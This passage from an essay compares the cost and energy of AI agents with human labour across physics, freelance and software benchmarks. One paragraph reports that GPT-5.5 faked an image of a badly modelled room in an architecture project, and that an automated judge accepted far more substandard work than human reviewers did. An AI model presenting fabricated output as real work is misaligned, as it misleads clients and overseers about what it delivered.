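The agents attempted each problem only once with web access, so another run might give slightly different scores. A more serious limit is that these are what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends an existing result. A specialist had already chosen the question and reduced it to a calculation, which is often the late stage of a research project. Chandra and colleagues write that, in their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction when a problem turns out to be too hard, and at choosing interesting new problems. The $2.37 is therefore the price of a day's calculation, and multiplying it by the number of working days in a year would not give the price of a physicist's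 work for that year.

Larger tasks cost more. *FrontierPhysics (2026)* tests agents on physics research from start to finish. GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost an average of $26.91 per task. The median was $15.24, but a few expensive tasks raised the average, and one in twenty cost more than $90. Even those cost less than an hour of an expert's time.

The choice of model can affect the cost more than the choice of task. On one set of engineering problems in *PhysDesignBench (2026)*, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.417 at $32.98 per task, while the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.399 at $4.59. The smaller model's score was 4% lower, and it cost 86% less. Both prices include failed attempts but exclude the cost of running simulations.

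When a task is at the edge of what a model can do, most of the money goes on failed attempts. *FrontierMath Erdős (2026)* gave five models one attempt at each of 68 open mathematical conjectures, with a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, plus a third for $405. Its attempts overran the budget because the testers had metered its spending at about half the true price. The other four models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each, or about $36,000 in all, which adds about $12,000 to the cost of each success. That would pay a mathematician $100 an hour for three weeks. Three weeks was presumably not enough for the people who had tried these conjectures, since they were still open, so $12,000 may be less than a human solution would cost.

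### Freelance projects

The broadest test of paid work uses jobs that freelancers had already completed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers 240 projects in fields such as animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The freelancers reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project and charging $633, or about $22 an hour. AI agents received the same instructions and files. Three people compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it.

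In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Other agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. About 18% of deliverables contained corrupted or unusable files. The successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and simple data graphics.

An agent's attempt cost $2.34 on average, however, and a check took 11.4 minutes, or about $4.20 at the freelancers' own rate. If Manus cost as much as the average agent, an attempt and one check came to about $6.50. The projects that Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so trying it on every project would have saved about $7 per attempt before those costs. A client who did so would have roughly broken even, despite a failure rate of 97.5%. Paying a second checker would have resulted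 in a loss. The checkers could also compare the work with the freelancer's finished version, which a real client would not have.

Later models did far better but could cost far more to run. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gave newer agents professional software, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI to criticise their drafts. It reports only the agents' spending limits, not their average spending. The table compares those limits with the break-even price, which is the most a client could pay for an AI attempt and its checking before hiring a freelancer directly became cheaper. This price is the share of projects accepted multiplied by $633.

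| Agent | Work accepted | Spending limit per project | Break-even price per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | $30 | $16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Not published | $261 |

On average, an attempt by Claude Fable 5 that used its whole budget would have lost money. Most attempts used less, so the typical attempt may still have earned back its cost.

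The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for a model released in November 2026. Anthropic gives no cost per project. It charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than for the previous version. If the $150 limit still applied, an attempt plus a check would cost at most about $154, well below the break-even price. But Manus succeeded mainly on cheaper projects, which were worth about half the average. If the same is true of Fable 5.2, the break-even price falls to about $125, and an attempt that used the full $150 would again lose money.

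Even if AI attempts were free, the whole set of projects would not be cheap, because at a success rate of 41.3% the client would still have to pay people to do the other 58.7%.

The Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge to avoid the cost of human checking. It had tuned the judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work while people accepted only 6.3%, so well over half of what the judge accepted was below standard. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a room it had modelled badly, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice. A client who relied on such a judge would save money on checking but would pay for some substandard work.

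A high score would not mean that AI could take over whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this test and two similar ones are well defined and relatively self-contained. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs a team or conversations with a client, so the index overstates what AI can do in that part of the market. They also left out most content writing because AI could already do much of it, so the index understates what AI can do there.

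In software, people may remain the larger expense even when agents write most of the code. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents? (2026)* simulates teams of developers and agents, counting salaries, tokens and the cost of bugs that reach customers. In most scenarios, the cheapest team spends more on people than on agents. With the most capable and cheapest agents, the cheapest team's developers spend 88 to 90% of their coding time fixing bugs. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions, but they are consistent with the physics example, where an hour of checking costs more than forty times as much as the answer.

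### Does an hour of AI work get more expensive as tasks get longer?

METR measures an AI model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to *The Customer Is the Builder (2026)*, the longest horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. Extending that trend gives an estimate of when a model might do a month-long task, but not of what the task would cost.

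In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord tried to fill this gap in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He used a METR chart of how each model's horizon grows with spending per task. He divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly rate, which can be compared with the $120 an hour that the chart implies for a software engineer.

Each model has a point where its hourly cost is lowest, after which extra spending achieves less and less. At that point, Grok 4 cost 40 cents an hour and OpenAI's o3 cost $40. Near the limit of their abilities, Grok 4 cost $13 an hour, and o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. These models still failed half the time. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising along with time horizons. If so, models would first manage long tasks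 at prices no ordinary business would pay, and cheaper versions would follow.

Ord warned that the rates for OpenAI's models were probably too high, because METR had estimated their prices from an older and more expensive model. Dividing the spending limit by the time horizon also overstates the cost of a typical task of that length, because the limit has to be high enough to pay for the most expensive long tasks. A two-hour horizon, for example, depends partly on successes at tasks that take people four hours or more.

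METR's records of individual runs point to much lower costs. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Across recent models, successful runs on tasks near the 50% horizon cost roughly 3% as much as a person doing the same work, and this share has not risen as horizons have lengthened. These figures exclude failed runs. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, a 50% success rate doubles the share to about 6%, not counting the cost of checking the results. Ord's concern seems justified for the record-setting runs that use the most computing, but not for typical tasks within a model's range.

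The extra cost of using an AI capability when it first appears also shrinks quickly. On Aider, a coding benchmark, the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of the tasks cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025. *The Customer Is the Builder* notes that these prices cover only a test run, and that a finished product would also need deployment and maintenance. Still, the price fell 39-fold in eight months. At that rate, AI that costs ten times as much as a person for a task could match the person's cost within half a year, provided it can do the task reliably.

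### The energy used for a task

The median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, according to *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale (2025)*. The figure includes idle machines and data-centre overheads as well as the AI chips, but not the energy used to train the model. A brain uses that much energy in 43 seconds and a whole body in about seven seconds. Because the figure is a median, it describes ordinary prompts and can't be used to estimate the energy used in long reasoning or by an agent that works for hours.

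*The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans* (Tomlinson et al., 2024) estimates that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon dioxide than a person for a page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less for an illustration. The human figures are the yearly emissions of an average resident of the United States or India, scaled to the time the task takes. If a page takes 50 minutes to write, the human figure includes 50 minutes' worth of emissions from heating, driving and food.

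Those emissions, like the replaced bookkeeper's meals, continue when the writer stops writing. A better estimate counts only what the task adds. A laptop that draws 30 watts for 50 minutes uses 25 watt-hours, about a hundred times as much as the median Gemini prompt. AI still uses less energy, as long as one prompt produces a usable page and the writer doesn't keep using the laptop during the time saved. Several drafts and a careful edit would shrink the gap considerably.

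The price of running an agent gives a rough idea of how much energy it uses. At October's lower rent of $2.74 an hour, an H100 costs $1.57 per kilowatt-hour used. If all of the $2.33 per problem in *TheoPhysEval* had gone to renting H100s, GPT-6 Astra would have used about 1.5 kilowatt-hours per problem. The actual figure is probably lower, since the price also covers research and profit, but it could be higher if OpenAI pays much less than the market rate for its chips. Over an eight-hour day, an expert's brain uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours and the expert's body uses 0.93. Prices alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether GPT-6 Astra has reached energy parity on this work. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference in energy is worth a few cents.

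### A language model at the speed of speech

An open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, allows a closer comparison with the brain. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking (2026)* examines the energy used to develop Olmo 3, a family of such models with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The larger one uses all of its parameters for every token it writes, with roughly one multiplication and one addition for each. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so speech at 150 words a minute is 3.3 tokens a second. The computing required is

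2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰ parameters) × 3.3 tokens per second ≈ 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s

At a typing speed of 40 words a minute, the model needs about 6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At speaking speed, it needs about a 5,000th of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and about a fiftieth of his lowest estimate. A model with thirty times as many active parameters would still need less than a hundredth of the central estimate at speaking speed.

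This shows that the conversion factor K, which Cotra put at ten for the full range of human abilities, can fall far below one when the job is narrow. It doesn't show that the estimates for the brain are too high, because a person who is speaking also sees, keeps their balance and forms memories, and can do many things that Olmo 3 can't.

The power needed per person depends mostly on how many people share the chip. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up 64 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. To write a token, the chip must read all 64 gigabytes from memory, and at 3.35 trillion bytes a second it can do that about 52 times a second. When it writes 50 texts at once, each read produces one token for every text. The table divides the H100's 1,750 watts, including overhead, among the people it could serve at speaking speed.

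| Use of the chip | Tokens per second | People served | Power per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, chip mostly idle | 3.3 | 1 | Up to 1,750 W |
| One text at a time, without pause | 52 | 16 | 110 W |
| 50 short texts at a time, without pause | 2,600 | 780 | 2.2 W |

The same model can therefore use almost 90 times as much power as a brain or about a ninth as much. In the last row the chip does only a sixth of the arithmetic it could, so adding users could lower the figure further. Memory limits the number of users, because the chip has only 16 gigabytes left for their texts. At November's median rent of $3.92 an hour for the whole chip, an hour of speech in the last row costs half a cent.

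Hidden reasoning pushes the energy figures back up because the model also writes steps that the user often doesn't see. The reasoning versions of Olmo 3 wrote an average of more than 10,000 tokens per attempt during part of their training. Suppose a visible answer has 300 tokens, or 90 seconds of speech. Without reasoning, it takes about 200 joules at the rate in the table's last row, while a brain uses 1,800 joules in 90 seconds. If the model writes 10,000 tokens to produce the answer, it uses at least 6,700 joules, or 1.9 watt-hours. The actual figure would be higher because fewer texts of that length fit in the chip's memory at once.

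The 6,700 joules the reasoning model uses would run a brain for about five and a half minutes. The model is therefore far less efficient than a brain for a remark in conversation, but it probably uses less energy on a problem that would take a person an hour, even if the chip is serving only a few users.

Customers pay for this reasoning. According to *Exstill (2026)*, AI companies sell reasoning effort as a setting, and OpenAI bills the hidden tokens at the same rate as the answer. At Claude Fable 5.2's price, 300 tokens cost 1.2 cents and 10,000 cost 40 cents. In *FrontierPhysics*, moving GPT-5.6 Sol from its second-highest setting to its highest raised the average cost of a task from $2.79 to $10.35. A quoted price for a job done by AI is therefore incomplete unless it includes the setting.

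### Do people and machines find the same problems expensive?

If a minute of human thought corresponded to a fixed number of tokens, forecasters could price any job from the time it takes a person. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, published in PNAS in November 2025, seems at first to offer such a rate. De Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models several kinds of reasoning problems, and found that the models wrote more tokens on problems that took people longer.

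*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found further evidence of the pattern in problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts. The form of these problems doesn't show how hard they are, so a model is less able to imitate effort without searching for an answer. Models and people also tended to make similar mistakes.

But a correlation between token counts and human times doesn't establish how many tokens a model uses per second of human work. Suppose three problems take people 10, 20 and 40 seconds. One model writes 200, 400 and 800 tokens, and another writes 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000. Both correlate perfectly with the human times, but the second uses 25 times as many tokens. Each token also takes about ten times as much arithmetic in a model with ten times as many active parameters. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial (2026)*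 calls token counts a "coarse proxy" for computation. It also found, for two models from the same family, that changing the reasoning budget did not change how well their effort tracked people's, so the effort setting can change the cost without changing the correlation.

Some of the critics who replied to the PNAS study questioned whether the written reasoning reflects real effort or is only a performance. De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of the text can predict how hard people find a problem even if the text doesn't faithfully record what the model did. That seems right for a study of difficulty. In either case, the hidden text adds to what the customer pays, because every token is billed.

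The pattern may not extend far beyond puzzles. In the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less successful on work that had taken people longer. Agents still can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Knowing how long a job takes a person is therefore not enough to predict whether AI can do it or what it would cost.

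### Where cost parity has arrived

AI already costs far less than people for work that comes with clear instructions and needs little checking, including the physics calculations, many software tasks of an hour or two, and high-volume annotation. On the freelance projects, a client who tries AI first probably saves money in late 2026, but this is uncertain because spending figures are missing. AI has not reached cost parity on most of those projects, because the best agent still fails them. These tests also give no evidence that it has reached parity on jobs built around teams, clients or physical work.

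Differences in wages further widen the range of dates at which AI becomes cheaper. Suppose an AI attempt and its check cost $60 and succeed half the time. Trying the AI first then saves money on average if a person would charge more than $120 for the job. An engineer who charges $120 an hour reaches that price after one hour, while a freelancer who charges $22 an hour reaches it after about five and a half. On the same day, trying the same model first on a two-hour job would therefore save money if the alternative is the engineer, but lose money if it is the freelancer.

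The parity formula for hardware leaves out most of these costs. It predicts how fast c falls, but c is already the smallest part of the cost in several of these examples. If GPT-6 Astra's price for a physics problem fell to zero, the total with an hour's checking would drop from $104 to $102. Further savings on that problem depend on whether physicists can check an answer in ten minutes, or come to trust the AI enough not to check it.
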